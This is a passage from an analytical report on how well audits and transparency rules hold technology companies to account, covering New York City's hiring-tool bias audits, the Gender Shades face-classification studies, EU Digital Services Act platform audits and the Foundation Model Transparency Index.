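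Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 per cent used test data, and the rest did not make clear which they had used. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about bias. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit did not measure the hiring tool. In another, every group had the same selection rate.

Auditors may pool historical data from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to contain results from the same underlying analyses. Employers often set different pass marks for the same tool, so pooled results may reveal little about the employer that posts them.

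Groves and colleagues, whose research overlaps with the Ada Lovelace Institute's, interviewed auditors who worried about access to data. The auditors also worried that the law leaves so much open to interpretation that a client acting in bad faith could pick the data that suited it. The researchers also analysed public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had helped shape the definition of a covered tool.

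The published results can look better or worse depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. Wright and colleagues found that 96 per cent of 386 ratios, taken from 13 distinct reports, were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The samples differ, but the two results are compatible. A full audit has 23 ratios, of which three equal 1 by definition because they belong to the most-selected groups. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, 56 per cent of audits would have at least one ratio below 0.8 (1 − 0.96²⁰). Real ratios aren't independent, and many of the low ones may come from small groups. None of the low ratios in the larger sample came from a comparison by sex alone.

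Missing data makes all these figures less certain. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. For the audits that reported how many applicants were unknown, Gerchick and colleagues applied the bounds described above and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. The second figure is more realistic, though it still uses the lowest possible selection rate for each group.

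Companies sometimes described such results very confidently. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools whose audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

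### The state's audit of the city

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then the department's commissioner, told a council committee that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it. Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and reported that there had not been a significant number of complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. In those two years the department received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's public helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent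 of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Even with a working helpline, an applicant would rarely know that an employer had used a covered tool, let alone how much weight the recruiter gave its score.

The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

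All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed faults in documents it reviewed, but not how many employers had unlawfully published nothing, which is the larger unknown. The Comptroller also found that the department rarely looked for violations without a complaint, although the law allowed it to. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no such power.

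The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify how to complain, train its staff, check that audits are renewed every year and seek technical help from the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

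Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. The mayor has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine gave a speech shortly before an October council hearing on AI, setting out a strategy for regulating AI that stressed enforcing existing laws.

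It is unclear whether stronger general enforcement will extend to Local Law 144. In early 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it, and the Comptroller later described such actions as rare. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Hoodline reported in May on a separate bill that would create an office to take complaints through an online portal and recommend enforcement.

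### Whether vendors have changed their tools

The published audits cannot show whether vendors have improved their software. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 from 2023. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether the software had changed between the two years. Some of the later reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. A better impact ratio in the second year could therefore reflect a fix to the software, different applicants, or data pooled from different employers.

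Even if a vendor were known to have fixed a biased tool, it would be hard to show that the law prompted the fix. Employers and developers already had good reason to aim for a ratio of 0.8, because federal agencies use the four-fifths rule. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not a vendor based elsewhere. An audit also may not help a vendor find the fault. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors usually have no direct access to the vendor's software or training data. An auditor of Larkfield's tool could calculate the ratio of 0.70 without learning that the tool penalizes career gaps.

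Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. This changed how they hired, but it may not have helped applicants. The people who replace the software may be more or less biased than it was, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

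### A market for audits and the first public data

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it had to start from almost nothing. It created paying customers for algorithm auditors and gave them a shared, if crude, method. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, three of which had produced more than half of the reports. The law also gave researchers previously private figures on commercial hiring tools. Researchers learned from these public documents that audits can rest on random scores or leave out most applicants, and lawmakers elsewhere can use those findings to write better rules.

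Critics reply that employers with favourable audits are the most likely to publish them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 of the audits contain no ratio below 0.8. If 20 of those 60 employers publish, but only 2 of the other 40 do, then 91 per cent of the published audits contain no ratio below 0.8, compared with 60 per cent of all audits. About half of the published audits that have been collected do contain a ratio below 0.8, so either real employers are less selective than in this example or the unpublished audits are considerably worse. Consumer Reports mentions research, unpublished at the time, suggesting that many hiring tools fail to meet the federal threshold.

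Some of the law's defects would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would keep old and new audits in one public place, and that each audit identify the version of the tool. Researchers could then follow a tool from year to year. These changes would not affect employers that decide they are exempt unless lawmakers also widened the law's definition. The state bills that Fisher Phillips describes would widen it and let applicants sue developers and vendors as well as employers.

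Some states regulate AI hiring tools differently. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that using AI in employment decisions with a discriminatory effect has been a civil rights violation in Illinois since January 2026. Under Local Law 144, a discriminatory outcome is not in itself a violation. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination suits, which will give employers a reason to test their tools, but the law does not require them to publish the results.

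## Audits by outside researchers and audits of large online platforms

Auditors of New York's hiring tools depend on an employer or vendor for their data. Outside researchers can avoid this by testing a product that anyone can buy and publishing results that name the company, with or without its consent. They are independent of the company but can see only what its product does. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead requires the largest online platforms to hire an auditor every year and give it access to their data. These auditors can examine a platform's internal workings, but they have an incentive to keep the platform as a client.

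### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. Existing sets of test photographs showed mostly light-skinned faces, so software could score well overall and still fail on dark-skinned ones. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, and labelled each by sex and skin type. The software made almost no mistakes with light-skinned men, but misclassified between 21 and 35 per cent of dark-skinned women.

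The researchers sent each company its results before publishing them. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for dark-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Light-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
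| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Microsoft's mistakes on the about 270 dark-skinned women in the test set fell from roughly 56 to 4.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that naming a company makes it act. In 2018, the two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. But nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. The fact that dark-skinned women gained the most also proves little, because the error rate for light-skinned men was already close to zero and almost any improvement would have shown up in other groups.

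IBM's reply to the study is mixed evidence. The company announced a new version but said it had been working on it for months. It reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for dark-skinned women on photographs it had gathered itself, but Raji and Buolamwini later measured 17 per cent. My best guess is that the audit sped up work that was partly under way and showed the companies which group's errors to fix first.

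The gain may also be narrower than it looks in the table. Official portraits are well lit and face the camera, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a police database, a point Amazon made when it disputed its result. Fixing the fault an audit publicised can leave a related and more dangerous one in place. In December 2019 NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for African American and Asian faces as for white ones.

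Companies later withdrew or restricted some of the products. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, and Amazon paused police use of its software the same month. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed people's sex. The audits had given critics their best-known figures, but the 2020 decisions came during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and it is impossible to say how much the audits and the protests each contributed.

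Few public audits have been followed by a second measurement, as Gender Shades was. Birhane and colleagues reviewed the field in *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024) and concluded that only some audit studies lead to the intended accountability. Gender Shades had unusual advantages. The fault was easy to quantify, anyone could buy the products, and the companies could fix the fault by retraining a model without giving up revenue.

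### Facebook's privacy assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of sharing information that users had been told was private. Under a 2012 settlement order, Facebook had to run a privacy programme and hire an outside examiner to assess it every two years for twenty years.

The accounting firm PwC, which carried out the assessments, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked well enough in the two years to February 2017 to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. Facebook learned from a newspaper during that period, in December 2015, that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The app had collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never installed it. The public version of PwC's assessment did not mention this, and most users heard of it only in March 2018.

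PwC examined whether Facebook's controls operated as the company described them. Facebook's rules allowed apps to collect data about a user's friends, so much of the harm came from a feature working as designed. The controls could therefore pass the audit despite a major loss of privacy.

The Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and changed how the company is overseen. Assessors, whom the Commission can approve or remove, now have to gather and test evidence themselves instead of relying mainly on what managers tell them. Facebook must also report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users.

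### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services as a search engine in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a legal scholar's running summary of the law. OpenAI will therefore have to commission these audits too.

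Each year the platform first assesses the "systemic risks" of its own service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights and children. It must consider how its recommendation algorithms, moderation and advertising affect those risks, and then take measures to reduce the risks.

An outside firm then audits the platform's compliance with the act. The platform chooses the firm. It also pays for the audit, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) confirms. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends changes in the last two cases. The platform replies in an "audit implementation report", where it can refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons. It publishes all these documents but may redact them.

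Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, would call this a second-party audit because the auditor works under contract to the company. They reserve "third-party" for researchers, journalists, regulators and others without such a contract.

A negative audit carries no penalty itself, though it may help the Commission decide what to investigate. Enforcement is a separate process, in which the Commission can request information, open an investigation and announce a preliminary finding. It can then fine the platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order changes, or accept binding commitments in place of a fine.

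### What the auditors tested

The first audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) appeared in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's largest accounting firms, produced 17 of the 19. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the auditors mostly declined to interpret the law. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's parent company, ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation". The act requires Facebook to decide users' complaints without undue delay, and EY relied on the company's own definition of that, which was 72 hours. An auditor working this way can report that Facebook missed its own deadline, but cannot judge whether the deadline was too long.

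This approach can miss faults that any user could find. The act requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's and Instagram's version did not stay switched on, and Holznagel notes that the auditor did not raise the problem. For YouTube, EY checked that the main parameters in the recommendation code matched the company's public description, but stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems".

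In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok checked the same three sets of rules. One of these bans advertising based on profiling to users the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how the platform told minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure. Meta's auditors accepted the ages users had typed in. YouTube and Meta both passed. TikTok's auditors said they could not get enough evidence to tell whether users' choices had properly altered their recommendations throughout the year, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion.

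In the four reports, Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who admitted the limits of their tests tended to reach negative conclusions, while poorly supported claims tended to accompany positive ones. Four reports are a small sample, and the confidential versions may contain evidence that the public ones lack. Still, readers who compare platforms by their audit results may favor those whose auditors were less candid.

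The auditors have a reasonable defence. The law requires platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse" without stating how much risk is acceptable, and nobody had audited such a duty before. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) still describe the method for assessing risks to fundamental rights as underspecified in *Click, Branch, Audit*. If an auditor invents a standard, the Commission or a court may reject it. But at present, the companies write much of the standard that auditors apply to them, as Edelman found employers had done with civil rights law.

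### Withheld opinions and the case of X

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on some of the most important duties. Most declined to judge a platform's compliance with a duty if the Commission was already investigating it, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, counts four platforms whose auditors withheld opinions on systemic risk for this reason: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Holznagel argues that nothing in the act permits auditors to withhold opinions in this way.

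FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave its opinions anyway. It was the only auditor in that round to return a negative opinion on systemic risk. It found, for instance, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected those risks. X told FTI that it had assessed its data-related risks separately, but never gave FTI the assessment.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might eventually interpret the law differently. For the second round, X hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the industry group and withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors is legal, and some EU audit rules require it to protect independence. But X's public audit result on systemic risk changed from a negative opinion to no opinion, although nothing in the audits shows that X had fixed the faults.

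Pornhub has kept a critical auditor, FTI, but this has not led to better results so far. FTI has rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for two years running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub still refuses to check ages across the site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy.

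### Changes from one round to the next

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. It found that the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11 to 6 per cent, while the share of positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent.

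Those percentages leave out withheld opinions, so the negative share can fall even if compliance does not improve. Suppose auditors give 100 opinions, of which 11 are negative, and the next year they withhold five of the 11 and change nothing else. The negative share drops from 11 per cent to 6 out of 95, or 6.3 per cent. The second round also included four newly covered services. KPMG's figures do not show how much of the fall came from better compliance.

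The overall verdicts are even less informative. Nineteen of the 23 services in the second round received a negative one. X was among them because of the number of open investigations, although it had no negative opinion on any individual duty. Facebook and Instagram received no overall verdict for the same reason. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the largest share of any service, while Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive report. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion against every duty in the article, so a single fault could count as several negative opinions.

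Results for particular duties are more useful. Negative opinions on recommendation systems fell to zero from 13 to 25 per cent, depending on the rule. But the share of platforms that failed to give people who report illegal content a timely decision and information about appeals rose from 15 to 43 per cent. Auditors' advice on systemic risk was mostly about documentation. KPMG also found that several platforms had stopped showing any advertisements to minors. This is a real change in practice, but the act's ban on profiling minors is a better explanation for it than the audits are.

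The platforms' own risk assessments seem to have changed less. Liberties, a European civil-rights group, compared how the first two rounds covered elections and public debate and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms described or addressed the threats. The full study, Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, calls for ways to independently verify whether the platforms' countermeasures work.

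Companies began publishing the third round of audits in late 2026, and some reports are still missing. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Snapchat has added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks, and Google has added unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear what share of all AI-generated videos this was. The documents have become more specific, which could help a regulator, but they do not measure whether users are safer.

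### Researchers' access and advertising archives

Hired auditors mostly check whether a platform has the right process, while researchers with data can study what happens to users. In one study that Solarova and colleagues describe, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have been checking the system against false information. TikTok has since removed features that the researchers studied, so nobody can repeat the test in the same form.

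Under the DSA, researchers can request access to information that is already public on a platform, and since 29 October 2025 vetted researchers have been able to apply for internal data to study systemic risks. Platforms must also keep a public archive of advertisements that shows who paid for each one and whom it targeted. A researcher could use an archive to count scam advertisements without relying on the platform's own estimate. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to data.

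A positive audit opinion on researcher-access duties can mean little. KPMG found no negative opinions on these duties in the second round of audits, and noted that platforms had written procedures for handling requests. Because no requests arrived during the audit period, the auditors had approved these procedures without seeing them used.

The Commission has been tougher. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, for running an advertising archive that lacked essential data and was hard to use, obstructing researchers' access to public data, and displaying misleading "verified" badges. That month TikTok made binding commitments to show whole advertisements, including their links, in its archive and to update the archive within 24 hours. The EU's courts have helped by refusing to let Amazon and several pornography sites delay publishing information about their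 advertisers while the companies challenge their status under the act.

Better archives make harmful advertisements easier to find, but someone still has to look for them and act on what they find. KPMG reported in January 2026 that platforms were still struggling to make their archives consistently accessible.

### Changes won by enforcement

DSA fines had reached €870 million by early December 2026, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). Two Chinese marketplaces, AliExpress and Temu, account for 86 per cent of the total. Published audits were of little use in these cases. AliExpress's first auditor had withheld its opinion on systemic risk, and Temu had published no audit report by December 2025, a year and a half after it came under the DSA's strictest rules.

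The clearest change for users is to the tool for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024, published preliminary findings against Meta in October 2025, and made Meta's promises binding on 30 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to let users reach the tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 and to remove messages suggesting that they consult a lawyer first. In the first round of audits, EY had checked that Facebook's tool sent users a receipt, but withheld its opinion on whether the tool was easy to use because the Commission was investigating.

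Three days later, the European Commission issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements that users in the EU had seen billions of times. Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged through its first four yearly assessments, but the Commission believes the company did not take adequate measures against it. The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, among other steps. Meta can still contest the findings, and the Commission has not yet ordered any change.

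## Transparency reports and public scoring of AI developers

Meta's yearly assessments of scam advertising show that publishing a problem does not fix it. Supporters of transparency rules expect a less direct effect, in which someone reads the information and acts on it, and the company behaves better because it anticipates this.

Suppose a developer must publish how often its chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine. In response, a hospital might choose a competitor, an investor worry about lawsuits, a journalist write a story, a researcher look for the cause, or a regulator open an investigation. A developer that expects any of this may retrain the model before release to improve the figure. Disclosure would raise both the chance that the fault is detected and the sales the company could lose because of it. It will not have this effect if none of these people read the figure, or if the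 developer can leave it out.

### Who reads the disclosures

Ordinary users seem to get the least from developers' disclosures. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or put it into products, and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy. Among users, 28 per cent said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of builders and 49 per cent of policy specialists. System cards, the documents in which leading developers describe a new model and its safety tests, were known to 29 per cent of users and 73 per cent of builders.

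The survey recorded what people believed was available, which may differ from what companies publish, but a document users have never heard of can't influence their choices. When the survey described a health question, the share of users who ranked a statement of the system's limits among their three most useful features rose from 12 to 44 per cent. A warning next to the answer would serve them better than a long PDF. Yelp similarly showed diners hygiene scores while they were choosing a restaurant.

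Business customers need to know more, because a company that builds on a model takes on some of its risks. They may want to know where the training data came from and how the model did in safety tests. Public buyers have similar needs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scores model documentation against the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. An agency could use such scores to compare suppliers, though the benchmark does not show that any agency has changed what it buys.

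The best evidence on the other audiences comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on what they make public. An investor would want to know what a model cost to build, but only two developers disclosed this (about $10 million at IBM and $7–8 million at Writer, which sells AI to businesses). Large investors can ask for such figures privately, so published reports probably matter less to them.

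Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to reproduce those results. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

Journalists need comparable figures and notice of changes. A ranking gives them only the figures, and they could easily misread it. *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard of what providers disclose after release, cautions that a low score means missing public information, not misconduct.

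Regulators depend least on public reports because they can often demand confidential documents, but they still need to know what happens between releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a system card tied to a product launch can miss a company's internal use of its models, for example in AI research. It recommends reports on a fixed schedule.

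### How the index works

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies on transparency about their foundation models, which are roughly what the EU calls general-purpose AI models. At the launch, Rishi Bommasani, one of the leaders, hoped that the ranking would motivate companies to "improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

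Each of the 100 indicators is worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model and its release, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The remaining 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. For instance, a company can earn a point by publishing how much energy it used in the final training run.

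The team contacted 23 companies in 2025 and asked each for a report on its flagship model. Seven agreed and had four weeks to write one, with up to two more weeks on request. The team compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Ten companies did not take part, one of them because it did not see itself as an AI developer.

Two researchers then scored each report independently. They agreed on 89 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and could contest them or supply more information. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points.

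| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Wrote its own report? | Customers | Signed the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Yes | Businesses | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Yes | Businesses | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Yes | Businesses | No |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | No | Both | Yes |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Yes | Both | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Yes | Businesses | Yes |
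| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Yes | Both | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Not scored in 2024 | No | Both | No |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Yes | Consumers | No |
| Alibaba | 26 | Not scored in 2024 | No | Both | No |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | No | Both | Yes |
| Midjourney | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | No | Consumers | No |
| xAI | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | No | Both | In part |

Companies were most secretive about what goes into their models, averaging 9 points out of 34. IBM earned all 34, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Letting anyone download a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) does not guarantee openness about the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released weights and still scored in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that fully disclosed how its training data was put together.

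### Rising and falling averages

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The team made too many changes between editions for these averages to show that companies became more transparent and then less so.

In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. In 2024 it kept the same indicators but asked companies for reports, which let them publish facts that no search would have found. Much of the rise in scores came from these reports. The 2025 edition mixed the two methods, and companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the rest. The method explains part of that gap, but companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive.

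The indicators also changed in 2025. The team kept nine, derived 36 from older ones and added 55 new ones. Some became harder to satisfy, so a company could have lost points without changing what it disclosed. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in broad terms such as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

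The sample of companies matters even more. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by about 6 points, a third of the drop in the overall average. Most of the rest came from replacing five companies with four new ones, which averaged 21.5. The average for the six companies in all three editions rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, but the whole gain came from AI21 Labs and Amazon, while OpenAI and Meta fell sharply.

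The specific facts companies have stopped publishing are firmer evidence of a decline in transparency. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data and the energy used in training, but disclosed neither for its 2025 model. Meta had stated the number and type of chips it used, but later stated only the type and the hours of use. The companies declined to give this information for new models, though they mostly did not retract what they had said about older ones.

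Some of the developers' reasons for withholding information have merit. Google argued that publishing its computing figures alongside other technical details could help competitors, or people with bad intentions, reconstruct its methods. Anthropic gave a general statement about protecting its competitive advantage for 27 of the 100 indicators.

### What moved the companies

The index has most clearly affected what companies disclose. In the 2024 round, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points. The companies supplied this information in answer to the team's questions, so it is reasonable to credit the index with much of the new disclosure. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing transparency reports. However, some of the answers only clarified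 existing practice, for example that a company did not employ people to create training data, and there is no sign in the scores that any company trained a model differently.

The type of customer a company serves may also affect its score. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. All four wrote their own reports, which helps, but the other three companies that did so (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged only 36. This fits the idea that business customers ask harder questions. However, the comparison covers very few companies, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. Another company declined to take part, arguing that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

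Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, public ranking can push a low-scoring developer to improve, but only until its rank is no longer embarrassing. But these companies also face similar lawsuits and competitors, and have the staff to write detailed usage policies, so their scores could be similar even if they don't care about rank. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, and Meta's answers differ noticeably from those of the other four.

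Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice (including xAI, which signed only part of it) averaged 45 points, about 11 more than those that did not. The gap is poor evidence that the Code increased disclosure, because the EU published it midway through the scoring, a year before penalties under the AI Act could begin, and companies that already disclose a lot give up less by signing. The gap also depends heavily on IBM, without which the signatories' average falls to 38 and their lead to 4 points. Wan and colleagues believe the Code had not yet affected the amount of disclosure, even though Bommasani helped write it and might have liked to find an effect.

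They expect the act's compulsory summaries of training data to raise scores in the next edition. That edition does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so the index cannot yet show what companies disclose now that the EU can fine them.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its purpose, training, test results and limitations. Researchers proposed the format in 2019, partly inspired by food labels. System cards are usually longer and also cover the safeguards around a model. Both began as voluntary practices. The largest studies of model cards use Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

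*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined about 75,000 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43 per cent had a model card, and these accounted for 90 per cent of downloads. Of these cards, 74 per cent had a section on training, but only 17 per cent had one on limitations and 15 per cent had one on evaluation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67 per cent of models had a card by 2025, though half of the cards had 238 words or fewer.

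More model cards have not brought much more detail. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a tool over 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found documented limitations for 17 per cent of them and an assessment of safety risks for 10 per cent. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 went beyond placeholder text, which a simple count of completed fields would have missed. The tool also found no statement of intended use for any model, probably because it failed to detect them, since Liang and colleagues had found many such sections.

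A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found better disclosure. Of the 100 model cards it checked, more than 90 per cent described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20 per cent covered interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its outputs. Results like these depend heavily on which models are chosen and how disclosure is counted.

Well-known developers also leave gaps. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and three others earned no points in the index for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reports on social impacts were less detailed than outsiders' evaluations, and that developers reported less about environmental impact and bias with successive models. But system cards sometimes gain useful content. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought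 Monitorability* (2026) credits OpenAI as the first developer to report, in a standard release document, how much monitoring a model's written reasoning helps.

Writing a model card could improve the model if filling in the section on limitations leads a developer to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, and then fix what it finds. The one experiment here measured downloads instead. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads over the next three weeks with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 per cent, with a margin of error from 11 to 48 per cent. The other batch, of 26, showed no clear effect, perhaps because the period included Thanksgiving. So users may respond to documentation, which gives developers some reason to write it. But a Hugging Face employee wrote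 all the cards, at about 40 minutes each, and the researchers did not examine whether anyone changed a model.

Some documentation requires no thought from the developer. About 85 per cent of the environmental sections in the 2022 sample came from automated tools that build a model and write part of its card.

### A base for rules or a substitute for action

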